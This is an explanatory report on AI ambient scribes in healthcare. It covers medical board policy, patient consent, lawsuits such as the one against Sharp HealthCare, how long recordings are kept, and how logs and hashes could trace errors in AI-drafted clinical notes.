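### State medical boards

The hospital rules do not cover most private practices, where state medical boards set the standard. The boards license and discipline doctors but have no power over the software. In April 2024 their national body, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. Under this policy, doctors still have a duty to review AI-made records for accuracy, and will probably be accountable if an inaccurate one harms a patient. Inadequate record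 keeping was already the basis for 6% of the boards' disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019, before ambient scribes were common.

The policy does not bind anyone until a state acts on it. The Medical Board of California (2026) describes the policy's contents as recommended best practices for boards. Under the New Mexico Medical Board's own policy (2025), doctors remain legally and professionally responsible for care decisions influenced by AI and must tell patients when they use it.

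A Texas statute, SB 1188, requires a practitioner who uses AI for diagnosis to disclose that use and to review all records created with AI to the standards of the Texas Medical Board. Because the duty applies to diagnostic use, a doctor whose AI scribe only writes up the conversation could argue that the law does not cover him. That argument gets weaker as vendors add features. Some scribes already prompt the doctor with clinical suggestions during the visit, according to the law firm McDermott.

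General rules on medical records may help patients more than rules on AI do. In its statement on medical records (2018, amended January 2026), the North Carolina Medical Board expects a prominent list of current medications that notes which are "actually taken". A note that lists a blood thinner the patient has stopped taking falls short of that standard, whether a person or an AI drafted it.

FSMB is now revisiting its policy. The workgroup announced in *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) has a broad task that includes documentation and disclosing AI use to patients, with particular emphasis on tools that work with little or no direct supervision by a doctor. Those tools are a problem for the present approach, which depends on a doctor's signature.

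### England, Australia and Alberta

Three bodies outside the United States have published advice detailed enough to compare. NHS England, which runs the English health service, published *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, and the UK's data protection regulator helped review it. The website that hosts this guidance stopped updating its content on March 31, 2026. Ahpra, which regulates Australian health practitioners, published *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare*. The College of Physicians and Surgeons of Alberta (CPSA), which regulates doctors in that Canadian province, rewrote its *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* (2025) in March 2026. The CPSA document is advice and does not set a standard of practice.

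| | FSMB (US) | NHS England | Ahpra (Australia) | CPSA (Alberta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Doctor should obtain it before using the tool | Implied consent is enough, but staff must tell the patient at the start and respect a refusal | Informed consent before recording | Informed consent, spoken or written; implied consent "not recommended" |
| Checking | Doctor reviews the record for accuracy | User checks every note, in time for a meaningful review | Practitioner checks accuracy and relevance | Doctor reviews and verifies all content |
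| Disclosure | Tell the patient when and how AI is used | Good practice to add a line to the note | Tell the patient, and ideally note the response in the record | Record the consent, and how and when AI was used |
| Correction | Part of the doctor's duty to review | Before filing; patients can also ask later | Part of the practitioner's duty to check | Before the text enters the record |

England and Alberta differ on consent mainly over whether silence counts. An English patient who hears about the scribe and says nothing has agreed to it. In Alberta, CPSA does not accept silence, arguing that implied consent leaves no reliable way to document what the patient knew or accepted. The College of Physicians and Surgeons of Nova Scotia, however, endorses guidance under which "knowledgeable implied consent" covers a streaming scribe, and posters or waiting-room screens can give patients the knowledge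 they need.

Australian advice on consent is stricter than England's, partly because recording a private conversation without consent can be a crime in Australia. Ahpra wants the software to require explicit consent before it starts. *Why AI scribes still need human oversight* (2025), the Health Professional Councils Authority's advice to doctors in New South Wales, suggests asking before the appointment so that patients have time to think. Patients can withdraw consent at any point, and the doctor should document it if they do.

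A record of consent does not show how freely the patient gave it. Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, discuss a hypothetical patient who refuses ambient listening on the form because she wants to ask about her drug use. Her new doctor tells her that he relies on the technology, so she gives in and does not ask her question. The chart would show valid consent and an accurate note of the visit, but the most important symptom would be missing because she never mentioned it.

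NHS England suggests ending a letter or summary with a line saying that an ambient scribe helped to write it and that a named professional has reviewed it and takes responsibility. Such lines will soon be too common to make another doctor read more carefully, but in a lawsuit, a lawyer who saw one would know to ask for the recording, the draft and the audit log. For scribes that do not connect to the clinical system, NHS England instead suggests a standard code labelled "Audio Dictation", which, taken literally, would mean that the doctor had dictated the words.

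The New South Wales regulator states the duty to check most bluntly: "You, and only you, are responsible for your records." This rule makes clear who is to blame for an error, but the experiments with planted errors suggest that it will not make the notes accurate. On the same page, the regulator tells doctors that scribes transcribe a conversation and do not import information from test results or scans. That is not true of every product, since the Amsterdam hospital's software reads the patient's chart. A doctor who believed it would have no reason to look for a line that came from an old medication list, which is the most likely source of the error in the example.

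English patients have stronger rights over the recording while it exists. They can ask for a copy of the audio and transcript under data protection law, and the organisation must pause deletion when the request arrives and answer within a month. A patient who disputes the accuracy of the data can also ask the organisation to restrict its use, which bars deletion until someone has considered the complaint. In the version of the example where the husband writes to the clinic on day 10, a request like this from the patient would have protected the audio whether or not a lawsuit was likely. NHS England says staff should mark a mistake in a recording so that nobody copies it into another record, but does not expect them to edit the recording.

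### The lawsuit against Sharp HealthCare

In the United States, the law on recording conversations probably protects patients more than the law on medical consent does. Gerke and Simon conclude that informed consent law, which typically applies to treatments and procedures, probably doesn't require doctors to tell patients they are using an ambient scribe. But more than a dozen states require everyone in a conversation to agree before anyone records it, according to McDermott. California is one of them. McDermott advises clinics to ask relatives in the room for consent as well.

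In late November 2025 Jose Saucedo filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, alleging that one of its clinics used Abridge, an ambient scribe, to record his appointment that July without his consent. He found out by reading his own notes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) reports that the complaint also accuses Sharp of falsely documenting that patients had consented. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says the suit alleges that the tool itself generated the false consent statements.

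Saucedo wants damages and an amendment to his medical records. The suit cites a state law that allows $5,000 per violation, according to ArcaMax. If a court counted each visit as a violation, 100,000 recorded visits would cost $500 million. Sharp has said it cannot comment on pending litigation, so its defence is not public. The case appears to still be pending, with no reported ruling on the allegations or on whether it can go ahead as a class action.

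For medical records, the allegation about consent statements is more serious than the one about recording. A line in the chart saying that the patient agreed would normally be a clinic's best evidence of consent. If software adds the line to every note, it is evidence only that the software was running. The doctor who signs the note still vouches for the line, and he is the one person who should remember whether he asked. The audio might settle the matter, because a doctor who asks after starting the recording also records the answer. UTHealth Houston advises its auditors to look for the reverse problem, notes that document the use of ambient software for patients who had declined it.

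Other patients have since filed similar suits. Holland & Knight lists a second California case, *Stewart v. Kurien*, with the same allegation about consent statements. TechTarget reports an April 2026 suit against Sutter Health and MemorialCare, also over Abridge. A Pennsylvania class action relies on the state's wiretapping law (O'Brien, 2026, *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*). Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio faces a claim that it let Abridge use recordings to improve its products (Van Alstin, *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*).

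An older criminal case suggests that a signed form may not defeat a claim like the one in Ohio. In *United States v. Hollern*, which Gerke and Simon describe, patients had agreed to let a chiropractor record them for medical purposes. He used the recordings to teach other chiropractors how to sell long courses of treatment, and a court convicted him under the federal wiretapping law.

### When a transcript joins the designated record set

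Saucedo's request to amend his records resembles one that patients can already make under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Patients have the right to get a copy of the information in their "designated record set" and to ask the provider to amend it. The set consists of medical and billing records, plus any other records the provider uses to make decisions about patients. McDermott advises that a scribe's recording and transcript may belong to the set, depending on the context, the timing and how clinicians work, but drafts do not.

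In the blood thinner example, if the doctor signs the note on the day of the visit and nobody opens the transcript again, the clinic can argue that the transcript was only a drafting aid. If he reopens it a week later to check what the patient said about side effects before changing her prescription, he has used it to make a decision about her, so it probably belongs to the set. The same is true if he has not finished the note when she comes back and a colleague treats her on the basis of the transcript. McDermott warns that this can happen by default, because a doctor who knows there is a transcript may put off finishing the note. Leaving the files with the software company does not take them out of the set, since the definition also covers records that others maintain on a provider's behalf.

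If the transcript is in the set, the clinic normally has 30 days to give her a copy. The signed note is certainly in the set, so she can ask the clinic to amend the false line, and it has 60 days to respond. It can refuse if it believes the note is accurate and complete. A clinic without the transcript might compare the note with her medication list, find that they agree, and refuse in good faith.

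She could then submit a statement of disagreement, which the clinic must include or summarize when it later discloses the disputed line. A statement written before her stroke would be strong evidence in the lawsuit, because she would have had no legal claim to support when she wrote it. If the clinic accepted the amendment, it could link the correction to the old line without erasing it, so a court could see both.

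Few courts have considered whether patients can obtain the recording. In *Raphael v. Mantei*, a Washington state patient wanted the audio of a telehealth visit that ended with her doctor withdrawing from her care. The visit took place in March 2026, according to Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?*. On August 7 a trial judge ruled that she had no right to the audio under the state's health information law, which exempts information that a provider compiles and uses solely for administrative purposes. The judge reasoned that helping a doctor write the note was such a purpose, according to Henry's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, published by the American Medical Association.

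The association had filed a brief supporting the clinic, arguing that a recording, like dictation or a doctor's handwritten jottings, is a temporary aid that contains none of the doctor's professional judgment. One weakness of this comparison is that dictation and jottings contain only the doctor's version of the visit, while a recording also contains the patient's own words, which a patient in a dispute needs.

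The ruling interprets state law and does not bind other courts. Access under HIPAA depends on whether the provider uses a record to make decisions, so a transcript that a doctor later consulted might be available under federal law even in Washington. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, however, and can only complain to the federal health department. The judge's reading of the access law also did not settle whether a patient who sues for malpractice can get the audio through discovery.

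### Source records in clinical trials

NHS England's guidance excludes research, which has different requirements. Companies testing a new drug follow an international guideline on good clinical practice, ICH E6(R3), which regulators in the United States and the European Union adopted in 2025. Investigators, the doctors who run a trial at each site, must keep source records, which are the original documents or data about each participant, such as charts, laboratory reports and diaries, or certified copies of them. Anyone who changes a source record must leave the earlier entry visible and the change traceable.

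A certified copy is one that someone has verified, with a dated signature, or that a process validated by the site has produced, to have the same information as the original. It must include relevant metadata, such as the time of recording. A duplicate audio file with a matching hash could qualify, but an AI summary could not, because it leaves out most of what people said. A transcript probably fails too, just as it does not count as a duplicate under the best evidence rule.

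So if the recording of a trial visit is the original, a site cannot delete it and keep only the note. The site might answer that the recording was never a source record, since under the guideline investigators decide before the trial starts what counts as one, and they could name the signed note. Doctors in trials have always written notes about conversations that nobody recorded. An inspector might reply that this conversation was recorded, and that the audio was the first and fullest account of it. Both readings are reasonable, and a careful site would ask the company and its regulator beforehand.

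Drug regulators have given only general advice that applies to AI-written notes. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance on AI that supports decisions about a drug. The agency asked companies to show that a model is credible for its task, but excluded uses that only save labour and do not affect patient safety or the reliability of a study. A company could claim that exclusion for ambient scribes, but the claim would be hard to defend in a trial that depends on which medicines people took, because audits often find medication errors in the scribes' notes.

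Suppose the woman in the example had been in a trial of a new blood thinner. A monitor working for the drug company would compare the trial's database with the signed note, find that both listed her as taking the drug, and record no discrepancy. The trial would then count her stroke as a failure of a drug she had stopped taking two weeks before the visit. One such error would hardly matter among thousands of participants. But if the software regularly recorded what was on the medication list instead of what people said, the trial would overstate how many of them were taking the drug, and comparing the database with the notes would never reveal it.

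## Is the recording of a medical visit kept?

The recording is usually not kept for long. Most US health systems that publish a retention period delete the audio within 30 days, and no federal rule requires them to keep it in ordinary care. The signed note stays in the chart for years. Malpractice insurers and health lawyers generally favour this arrangement, under which the best evidence of what was said is gone by the time most patients would think of suing.

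### How long clinics and vendors keep the audio

Health systems tend to tell patients about deletion in a line or two on a web page. UCSF Health deletes recordings within 30 days. CPCMG, a medical group, gives the same period for audio and transcripts on its page about its scribe, *Ambient Documentation (Abridge)*, and says this leaves time for quality checks. Penn Medicine tells patients that it routinely deletes the audio after "a short time" but gives no number. UCLA Health keeps both audio and transcript for 14 days, according to its chief AI officer, Paul Lukac, in a New York Times article that the Oman Observer reprinted as *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* (2026).

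UC Davis Health has published two different periods for keeping recordings. *Clinical Note-Taking Technology*, its page for patients, gives the period as 30 days. But in December, UC Davis Health (2025) quoted a staff member as saying that the recording "disappears within 10 days". The policy may have changed, or the hospital and its vendor may delete separate copies at different times. A patient who asked for the recording on day 20 could not tell from these two sources whether a copy still existed.

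Vendors set their own limits on how long they keep recordings. According to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Dragon Copilot*, its widely used scribe keeps audio and transcripts for up to 90 days. Microsoft keeps doctors' dictation for 180 days so that the software can adapt to each user.

Athelas lets each clinic set how many days to keep audio and transcripts, with a minimum of one, and its software deletes older files every night. If a clinic doesn't enter a number, the software deletes nothing, so a small practice could keep years of conversations without having decided to. SimplePractice deletes the audio as soon as it has a transcript, but it can keep a version of the transcript without identifying details after the clinician signs the note or a seven-day review window ends. SigmaMD also deletes the audio but treats the transcript as part of the patient's record.

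The table applies these periods to the blood thinner example, in the version where the woman has her stroke on day 30 and her lawyer writes to the clinic on day 60.

| Organisation or product | Retention period | What her lawyer could still get on day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA Health | Audio and transcript, 14 days | Neither |
| UCSF Health | Audio, up to 30 days | No audio |
| CPCMG | Audio and transcript, 30 days | Neither |
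| Microsoft Dragon Copilot | Audio and transcript, up to 90 days | Possibly both |
| Athelas | Set by the clinic; no deletion if the field is blank | Depends on the clinic |
| SigmaMD | Audio, a limited period; transcript, with the patient's record | The transcript |

Patients often have two years or more to sue, so a 30-day recording covers about the first 4% of that time.

### What the law requires

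McDermott explains that HIPAA's six-year retention rule covers certain compliance documents, while state law determines how long providers keep medical records. Those documents include a clinic's written privacy policies, so a clinic that erases every recording after 30 days may have to keep its deletion policy for six years. HIPAA lets patients see recordings in their designated record set, but only while the clinic still has them.

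Medicare requires hospitals to keep medical records for at least five years, and state periods are often longer. Texas generally requires doctors to keep records for seven years after they last treat a patient. These rules do not settle whether a recording counts as a medical record. McDermott tells providers to work that out for themselves, and Thompson Coburn's *Compliance Considerations and Practical Guidance for Deploying AI Scribes in Healthcare* advises them to state in their policies whether audio and draft transcripts belong to the set of records that patients can see. Much therefore depends on what the clinic decides. At a clinic that uses SigmaMD, the transcript is part of the patient's record, so the state's retention period should apply to it, while UCLA Health can delete a very similar transcript after two weeks.

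If the doctor never finishes the note, the transcript might be the only account of the visit. Deleting it on schedule could then break the law, because the clinic would not have the record that the state requires. McDermott suggests sending doctors reminders to finish their notes.

The Washington ruling in *Raphael v. Mantei* that scribe audio serves an administrative purpose gives clinics some support, but it concerned a patient's access to a recording, not how long the clinic had to keep it. Henry reports that the clinic used DAX, a Microsoft scribe. Under a 90-day limit, the audio of the March visit would have been deleted before the August ruling unless someone had paused the process.

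NHS England advises that once a professional has signed off the summary, the organisation "could" delete the recording and transcript. The summary becomes part of the health record, which hospitals generally keep for eight years after an adult's last treatment. NHS England makes an exception for organisations that need recordings to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. But in its suggested script, clinicians tell patients without exception that "the recording will be deleted once I have checked that the notes are accurate." A hospital that wanted to keep recordings to check the tool would have to tell patients something different.

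NHS England also advises that correcting the note and deleting the audio satisfies a patient's right to have wrong data corrected. But deleting the audio removes the easiest way to find a mistake that nobody has noticed yet.

### The insurers' and lawyers' case for deletion

In *Always On*, Byrne (2025), a regional risk manager at the malpractice insurer ProAssurance, writes that if a system keeps a complete recording, it "will undoubtedly be discoverable", meaning that the patient's lawyer can demand it. Even a small mismatch between the recording and the note could cast doubt on the whole medical record and suggest that the doctor did not review the draft properly. Byrne sees "scant justification" for keeping the audio once the note is accurate and in the chart. He also recommends a written retention policy, because a clinic that follows one consistently should be able to fend off accusations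 that it destroyed evidence.

ProAssurance pays when the doctors it insures lose, so it has an interest in limiting what patients can prove. It also gains when doctors make fewer mistakes, but Byrne does not consider whether keeping recordings might help them do so. His advice also assumes that the note is accurate, and the published audits give little reason to be confident that it is.

The law firm Epstein Becker Green, which represents health systems, takes a milder position. One of its lawyers, Jim Flynn, warns that keeping too much also creates litigation risk and that "excess AI artifacts muddy that narrative", meaning the account in the doctor's note. His colleague Alaap Shah recommends keeping system logs and confidence scores out of the chart, in a separate repository that the organisation can use to show it managed the risk responsibly. Drafts would follow a retention policy. Separate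 storage keeps the chart readable, but it probably does not protect the files from discovery, since a lawyer can request them wherever the clinic keeps them.

The privacy argument is stronger than the argument about lawsuits, and protecting privacy benefits patients as well as clinics. Physicians Practice (2026) points out that each visit produces an audio stream, a transcript, a draft and data about the visit, all held by a vendor. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* notes that patients also talk about relatives and friends, who never agreed to a recording. A thief who stole the audio could hear a patient describe her depression in her own voice, rather than just read the diagnosis in her chart. Sharona Hoffman, a law professor quoted by Oman Observer, thinks scribe data is not necessarily more exposed than other medical data. Lukac said in the same article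 that the risk is greater when doctors use a scribe without a formal contract.

But privacy justifies only part of current practice. A clinic worried about breaches has a good reason to delete its copy quickly, but it could offer the patient a copy of the recording first, which UCSF Health refuses to do. Deletion also doesn't always remove everything a company has learned from a visit, since Microsoft uses de-identified or pseudonymised data to improve its models.

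### Goodman and Morgan's case for keeping transcripts

In *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, December 2025), Goodman and Morgan argue against deleting transcripts. They say hospitals treat transcripts as a dangerous by-product when they are valuable for research and for checking the software. IPCSG's *AI Medical Scribes* summarises the article for prostate cancer patients.

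The article includes an invented transcript and the note drafted from it. A patient describes back pain "like fire across the side". It hurts to the touch, ibuprofen has not helped, and moving does not make it worse. The diagnosis in the draft note is musculoskeletal back pain, and the plan is physical therapy. The patient's words might suggest shingles without a rash, which causes burning pain and sensitive skin. Another doctor reading the note would have no reason to think of shingles, because the note omits the details that point to it.

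Unlike the false line about the blood thinner, which a checker could disprove with the transcript, "back pain" is true but incomplete. The doctor also heard the patient's description, and a doctor writing her own note might have shortened it just as much. The example is therefore a better argument for keeping transcripts than for blaming the software.

Goodman and Morgan claim that most US institutions, and perhaps all, delete transcripts once the note is final. Their evidence is thin because institutions had not made their policies public, so they relied on conversations with colleagues and discussions in national research and legal networks. The policies of UCLA Health and CPCMG also call for deletion, but a fixed number of days after the visit rather than when the note is final. Small practices may differ more, since some vendors keep transcripts unless told otherwise. Goodman and Morgan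 suggest anonymous surveys so that institutions can learn what others do, which would also test their claim.

They attribute deletion mainly to fear of malpractice suits. Institutions keep transcripts long enough for doctors to edit the notes, then destroy the transcripts before lawyers would typically file a case. According to IPCSG, committees led by lawyers usually make the decision, and they see the possible harms of keeping transcripts but not the benefits. Some AI companies, however, keep de-identified transcripts and recordings to build future products.

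Their proposals depend on how the hospital would use the transcript:

| Transcript | Protection proposed | Could the woman in the example use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently de-identified | Nobody can link it to a patient or doctor | No, because nobody could find hers |
| Kept only for quality improvement | Existing law may shield it from discovery | Probably not, if the shield holds |
| Linked to the patient, for broad research | New legal safe harbours, or "blackout" periods during which malpractice lawyers could not obtain it | Not while the protection lasts |

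Permanent de-identification would remove much of the legal risk, but it would also rule out some of the research they want. For example, they ask whether patients with rare cancers mention subtle symptoms years before diagnosis, which nobody could answer without linking old transcripts to later diagnoses. To measure how often scribes make mistakes, a hospital would also have to keep each transcript with its note and remove names from both.

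The federal law that protects patient safety reports may not protect a visit transcript kept for quality improvement. The law excludes a patient's medical record and other original records, and a patient's lawyer would argue that the transcript is an original record.

*Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for Europe. A hospital would delete the audio after a short period for checking the transcript, then keep pseudonymised transcripts so that independent auditors could compare what doctors said with clinical guidelines. Someone with the key can link pseudonymised data back to a person, so it remains personal data under European law and could be easier to trace in a lawsuit. The paper is a policy argument, and nobody has yet tested the scheme at scale.

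A safe harbour would leave the patient in the example worse off only if the clinic would otherwise have kept the transcript. If the clinic would have deleted it, the safe harbour might at least let a researcher discover that the scribe copies old medication lists. Henry reports that the American Medical Association wants to go further and protect scribe recordings from litigation discovery altogether. If courts agreed, Byrne's main reason for deleting them would disappear.

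### Does deletion protect the doctor?

Deleting the recording protects the doctor from some claims but not others, depending on what happened at the visit and what the note contains.

| What happened at the visit | Signed note | Clinic kept the recording | Clinic deleted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| She said she had stopped the drug | Still taking it | She can prove what she said | Her word against the note |
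| She said she was taking it | Still taking it | The doctor can prove what she said | Her word against the note |
| He warned her not to stop it | No mention of a warning | The doctor can prove the warning | His word against hers, and the note does not help him |
| Nobody mentioned the drug | Still taking it | The recording shows that he never asked | The note suggests that he did |

When the note is right, a recording adds little to the doctor's defence, because a signed note from the day of the visit is already good evidence, but a recording can ruin that defence when the note is wrong. This is the best argument for the insurers' advice. However, a recording can help the doctor when the note leaves out sound advice he gave, and omissions are among the most common errors in AI-written notes.

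Nobody has published data on whether recordings from ambient scribes more often help or hurt the defence. UC Davis's rough estimate of about 35 potentially serious errors per 1,000 signed notes would mean that the recording and the note agree on serious matters in more than 96% of visits. But visits that lead to lawsuits are not a random sample, because a patient harmed by an error in the note is more likely to sue than one whose note was right. Smaller mismatches are much more common, so a patient's lawyer with the transcript could often find something to ask the doctor about.

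An older programme is evidence on the other side. In 2017 Elwyn and colleagues reported in *JAMA* that the Barrow Neurological Institute in Phoenix routinely offered patients videos of their visits. Participating doctors, according to the paper, received a 10% reduction in the cost of their malpractice defence and an extra $1 million in liability cover. Whoever set those terms apparently expected video to reduce the cost of claims. But the doctors had agreed to be filmed, and may have been better communicators than most.

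Some organisations also see recordings as a defence. One reason a clinic might keep them, according to McDermott, is to document a patient's aggressive behaviour. Hippo Education's *Medical Malpractice and AI Scribing Apps* notes that a clinician can check the stored audio if someone disputes the note. Misrai and colleagues think a transcript that shows sound reasoning could help a doctor in court, though not in every dispute. They also warn that doctors who fear later scrutiny may start talking for the recording instead of the patient.

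No public malpractice case had centered on an ambient scribe by September 2026. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) quotes Bill Satterwhite, a doctor and lawyer, who cautions that "that doesn't mean there are zero". Lawsuits take years to surface, and many end in private settlements. Deleting the audio and transcript may also hide cases. The woman's lawyer would see a note that contradicts his client's account, and could easily treat the case as an ordinary dispute about memory without suspecting the software.

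### When patients record the visit

Even if a clinic deletes its recording, the patient may have made one too. In states that do not require everyone's consent, a patient can usually record a visit without asking. California requires everyone's consent, and UCSF Health generally does not permit private recordings there. It cites staff privacy, and adds that private recordings are not stored in a secure system or reviewed for accuracy. The security concern is reasonable, but the accuracy concern is odd, because an unedited recording is more accurate than any note written from it. Michael Turken, a doctor at UCSF Health, told the New York Times that patients can always ask, and that recording is already common in specialties such as oncology.

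If the woman had recorded the visit, deleting its own recording would no longer protect the clinic from the false line, and could even make its position worse. She might play only the part that helps her. The clinic could demand the rest of her file, but it would have no copy of its own to show whether she had cut or altered it. Goodman and Morgan similarly point out that institutions that destroy their transcripts lose a record that could settle disputes with patients who made their own.

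She would also have to preserve her recording once she expected to sue, and the clinic could demand it in discovery even if it showed that she had told the doctor she was still taking the drug.

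## How is chain of custody kept when software has rewritten the source?

Chain of custody for an ordinary digital file depends on proving that nobody has changed it. Software that writes a note or summary changes the source on purpose, so the custodian needs a log of what went into the software, what came out, and what people then did to the text. Few laws require such a complete log. The European Union's main logging rules for AI start in December 2027 at the earliest, and they probably won't cover software that only transcribes court hearings.

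### How examiners handle an ordinary file

Suppose police seize a voice recorder. A forensic examiner connects its memory card to her computer through a device that blocks writing to the card, copies the data, and computes a hash of the copy. She seals one copy, analyzes another, and logs everyone who opens either of them. Before trial she hashes the sealed copy again. If the two values match, the file the jury hears is the one she copied. In a US court, a Rule 902(14) certificate can replace her testimony about the match.

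The international standard ISO/IEC 27037 covers how investigators should identify, collect and preserve digital evidence. Guidelines from British police chiefs call for a record of every process that examiners apply to the evidence, so that an outsider could "examine those processes and achieve the same result". Neither document binds clinics, and the same result is hard to achieve with software that may word a note differently each time.

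### What a hash can show

A toy hash shows how the method works. Number the letters from a = 1 to z = 26 and start with a total of zero. For each letter of a word, multiply the total by 31, add the letter's number, divide by 997 and keep the remainder as the new total. The word "stopped" always gives 974.

| Text | Toy hash | Same as the source? | True to what she said? |
|---|---|---|---|
| stopped (an exact copy) | 974 | Yes | Yes |
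| started | 394 | No | No |
| quit | 511 | No | Yes |
| taking | 42 | No | No |

The toy hash has only 997 possible values, so about one altered word in a thousand would go undetected. SHA-256, a commonly used hash, has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so in practice two different files never share one.

The last two rows of the table show why a hash cannot test whether a summary is faithful. A scribe that changes "stopped" to "quit" keeps the patient's meaning, while one that changes it to "taking" reverses it. Neither word matches the source, and the values 511 and 42 don't show which one is faithful.

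A hash also can't restore a deleted recording. A clinic that deletes its audio but keeps the hash could still verify a copy found on the vendor's server. The hash wouldn't match the patient's own phone recording of the visit, because that is a different file.

### Chaining the steps together

A log needs protection too, since the person who keeps it may have a reason to change it. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash. If someone later alters the third entry, its hash will no longer match the one used to compute the fourth entry's hash.

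*Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vela and Pellicer, 2026) describes four levels of custody record. The weakest only logs who had access. The second uses a hash chain to make alterations detectable, and the third adds digital signatures that show who was responsible for each entry. At the fourth, many computers share the log so that no single custodian can rewrite it, though many proposals of this kind never get beyond a laboratory prototype.

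Their own system goes no further than the hash chain. It logs the hash of the input and output of every step, from loading the evidence to writing the report. On real cases it can use only a frozen model, and it checks the model's hash to prove that it is the version the laboratory certified. The system classifies network traffic as normal or as a type of attack, so its results do not carry over directly to transcripts, but it is a tested example of custody records for AI output.

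The chain of hashes accurately documented the model's use, but the model was defective. When Vela and Pellicer recorded 16 seconds of ordinary traffic from their own computer, the system labelled all 111 events as attacks. One cause was a fault in the certification process, which had trained the model only to tell normal traffic from abnormal, although the training data named the types of attack. After they fixed this and two other faults, the system classified about 87% of the same events as normal.

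One version with the fault scored 0.99 out of 1 on its laboratory test, but the field in its records that should have listed the attack types was empty. Someone reading the records closely could have found the problem before the live test revealed it. The corrected model, which has to distinguish 18 categories, scored 0.62. No court or practising lawyer has yet evaluated the system.

If a hash chain has no signatures, a custodian who controls the whole log can also alter an entry and recompute every hash after it. A clinic could easily guard against this by printing the latest hash on the summary that the patient takes home. If anyone later changed that entry or an earlier one, the recomputed hash would no longer match the one on the patient's copy.

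### A log for the blood thinner note

To connect a note to its source, the log has to record the source's hash, the time of each step, the software and model version, the prompt or template, and the settings. It also has to include the draft, each human edit, the sign-off, and a copy of anything the software read from the patient's chart.

This invented log covers the visit at which the woman told her doctor she had stopped taking her blood thinner. The hashes are shortened to four characters.

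| Time | Step | Went in | Came out | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12 | Recording ends | Sound | Audio, a91c | 12 minutes; noise reduction off |
| 10:13 | Transcription | a91c | Transcript, 5e07 | Speech software 4.2. At 06:10, patient: "I stopped the blood thinner two weeks ago" |
| 10:13 | Chart lookup | Her chart | Copy of medication list, c33d | Blood thinner listed as current; entry five months old |
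| 10:13 | Drafting | 5e07 and c33d | Draft, 08fb | Language model 7.1; "follow-up visit" template; temperature 0.3. Line 9: "Continues blood thinner" |
| 10:41 | Draft opened | 08fb | | Doctor's login |
| 10:42 | Edit | 08fb | Second version, e6d2 | Line 4: "left knee" changed to "right knee" |
| 10:42 | Sign-off | e6d2 | Signature on e6d2 | 70 seconds after opening |

An investigator can work backwards from the signed note. Line 9 is the same in the draft, so the doctor did not add it. The transcript contains the patient's sentence, and anyone can play the audio at 06:10 to confirm that the speech software transcribed it correctly. So the error came in at the drafting step, where the language model had two inputs that disagreed. The log also shows that the doctor read the draft closely enough to correct the detail about the knee but left line 9 unchanged.

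This works only if the clinic has kept the audio, the transcript, the draft and the copy of the medication list, which is the easiest item to overlook. If a nurse corrected the list after the woman's stroke, an investigator who opened the chart a year later would see the drug marked as stopped and might conclude that the model had invented line 9.

Existing logs hold much less. Draft One's log would cover little more than the opening and signing of the draft, and even California's police law does not require a record of the model version or settings.

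Twelve minutes of speech compressed to 32 kilobits per second takes up about 2.9 megabytes, and the rest of the log is text, so storage costs are not a serious obstacle. Privacy is a better reason for caution, as it is with recordings. Jim Flynn of Epstein Becker Green decides what belongs in the medical record by asking whether an AI output materially informed or documented a clinical decision. By that test, most of this log would stay out of the chart. That would do no harm if the clinic kept the log as long as the note, but if it deleted the log sooner, the error could no longer be traced.

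### Why running the software again may not give the same text

An investigator without the draft might try to recreate it by giving the software the same recording, but this may fail.

Language models give each possible next word a probability, then pick one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often they pick a less likely word. Even if the software had a 98% chance of choosing the same word at each point, it would reproduce a 350-word note less than once in 1,000 attempts (0.98³⁵⁰ ≈ 0.00085).

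Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always take the most probable word, but its calculations can still differ slightly between runs, because computers round their numbers and the order of the additions affects the result. For example, a machine that keeps three digits would add 100 and 0.4, round the sum to 100, add another 0.4 and get 100 again. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100.8 and round it to 101. The order can change with the hardware and with how many other requests the server is handling. When two words are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues the note from the new word.

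Vela and Pellicer also avoid the problem of retired models by freezing theirs, which is practical for a small classifier that a laboratory can keep on its own computer. A clinic usually rents its language model from a vendor and cannot freeze it. The version number in the log helps only if the vendor changes it whenever the model changes.

Storing the draft solves most of the problem, because nobody has to recreate it. But a stored draft does not show why the model wrote line 9. Repeated runs can help with that, even if no two drafts match. Suppose the investigator runs the model on the visit transcript 20 times with the old medication list and 20 times without it, and the false line appears in 14 of the drafts made with the list and none of the others. If the list made no difference, a split this uneven would happen less than twice in a million tries. She would have good evidence that the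 software copied the line from the list, and that other patients' notes may contain the same kind of error. The test requires the transcript, the copy of the list, and access to the same model.

### Links from the note to the transcript

Some AI scribes, including Abridge's, let a clinician select a passage in the note and see the part of the conversation behind it. The language model can create these links by citing lines of the transcript as it writes, or a separate program can add them afterwards by searching the transcript for the closest match to each sentence in the note.

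Links make checking much faster. At ten seconds a sentence, the doctor could check a 20-sentence note in a little over three minutes, compared with 12 to replay the visit. Links could also have exposed the false line about the blood thinner. If line 9 had linked to the medication list, the doctor would have seen that the statement did not come from the patient.

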